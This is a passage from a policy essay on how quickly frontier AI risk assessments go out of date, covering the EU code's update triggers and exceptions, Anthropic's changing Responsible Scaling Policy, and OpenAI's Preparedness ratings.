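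| 12 months | EU review of the safety framework | 17 times | 8 times | 3.6 times |

A six-month interval keeps the error below a factor of two only at METR's slowest doubling time. At a four-month doubling time, Anthropic's three extra months multiply the error by 1.7, but the extension was still right if hurried testers would have missed more than that. Anthropic had admitted that some of its earlier tests lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model try several times and keeping the best answer. A developer can get both speed and quality by running a quick check every three months and a full assessment every six. METR's own tests typically take at least one to two weeks, and even a quick check that took a month would fit this schedule. The EU code already calls for lighter tests between full ones, at points the developer chooses.

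In practice, new models and other triggers will probably prompt more updates than the calendar does. Under the EU code, a developer must update a Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risks. Examples include:

- more training, new tools or more computing power that changes what the model can do;
- a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one;
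- a development that undermines the validity of earlier tests.

The last of these would cover the faults in SWE-bench Verified if a report had relied heavily on it. METR's 20% correction might be too small to count. If the developer deliberately changes a model, it must finish updating the Model Report before releasing the changed version. Otherwise it has "a reasonable amount of time", which the code doesn't define. The code is much stricter about incidents. It requires an initial report within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and within five for a serious cybersecurity breach. A fixed limit for updating Model Reports, perhaps 30 days, would remove an obvious way to delay.

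The six-month duty also has exceptions. A developer can skip the update if the model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed, if a more capable model is less than a month from release, or if the model counts as at least as safe as one already assessed. The exception for unchanged models is reasonable for claims about the model itself, but attackers may learn new ways around its safeguards while the model stays the same. In that case only the triggers require an update, and they depend on someone noticing the new methods.

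One useful provision requires developers to estimate when they expect to have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of their models has reached, and to explain the assumptions behind the estimate. This gives the AI Office a date by which the current assessment is likely to be outdated, instead of an interval that is the same for every developer.

A conclusion can also go out of date when the policy behind it changes. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions issued between 24 February and 8 July 2026. The May version revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons and changed how Anthropic updates its assessments of individual models between regular reports. An unchanged model that was below the old threshold may not be below the new one, so any claim that a model is "below the threshold" should give the policy version as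 well as the test date. Anthropic plans to have outsiders review its Risk Reports, but GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the reports still rest largely on self-reporting.

Ratings under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sorts models by the danger they pose, can go out of date within months. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI took the precaution of treating GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" for hacking, the first model it had treated that way. About seven months later, it placed Astra at "Critical", two days before it began the rollout. A minister who had learned in February that OpenAI's most dangerous model was at "High", and planned to ask again in a year, would have been wrong for the last five months of that year.
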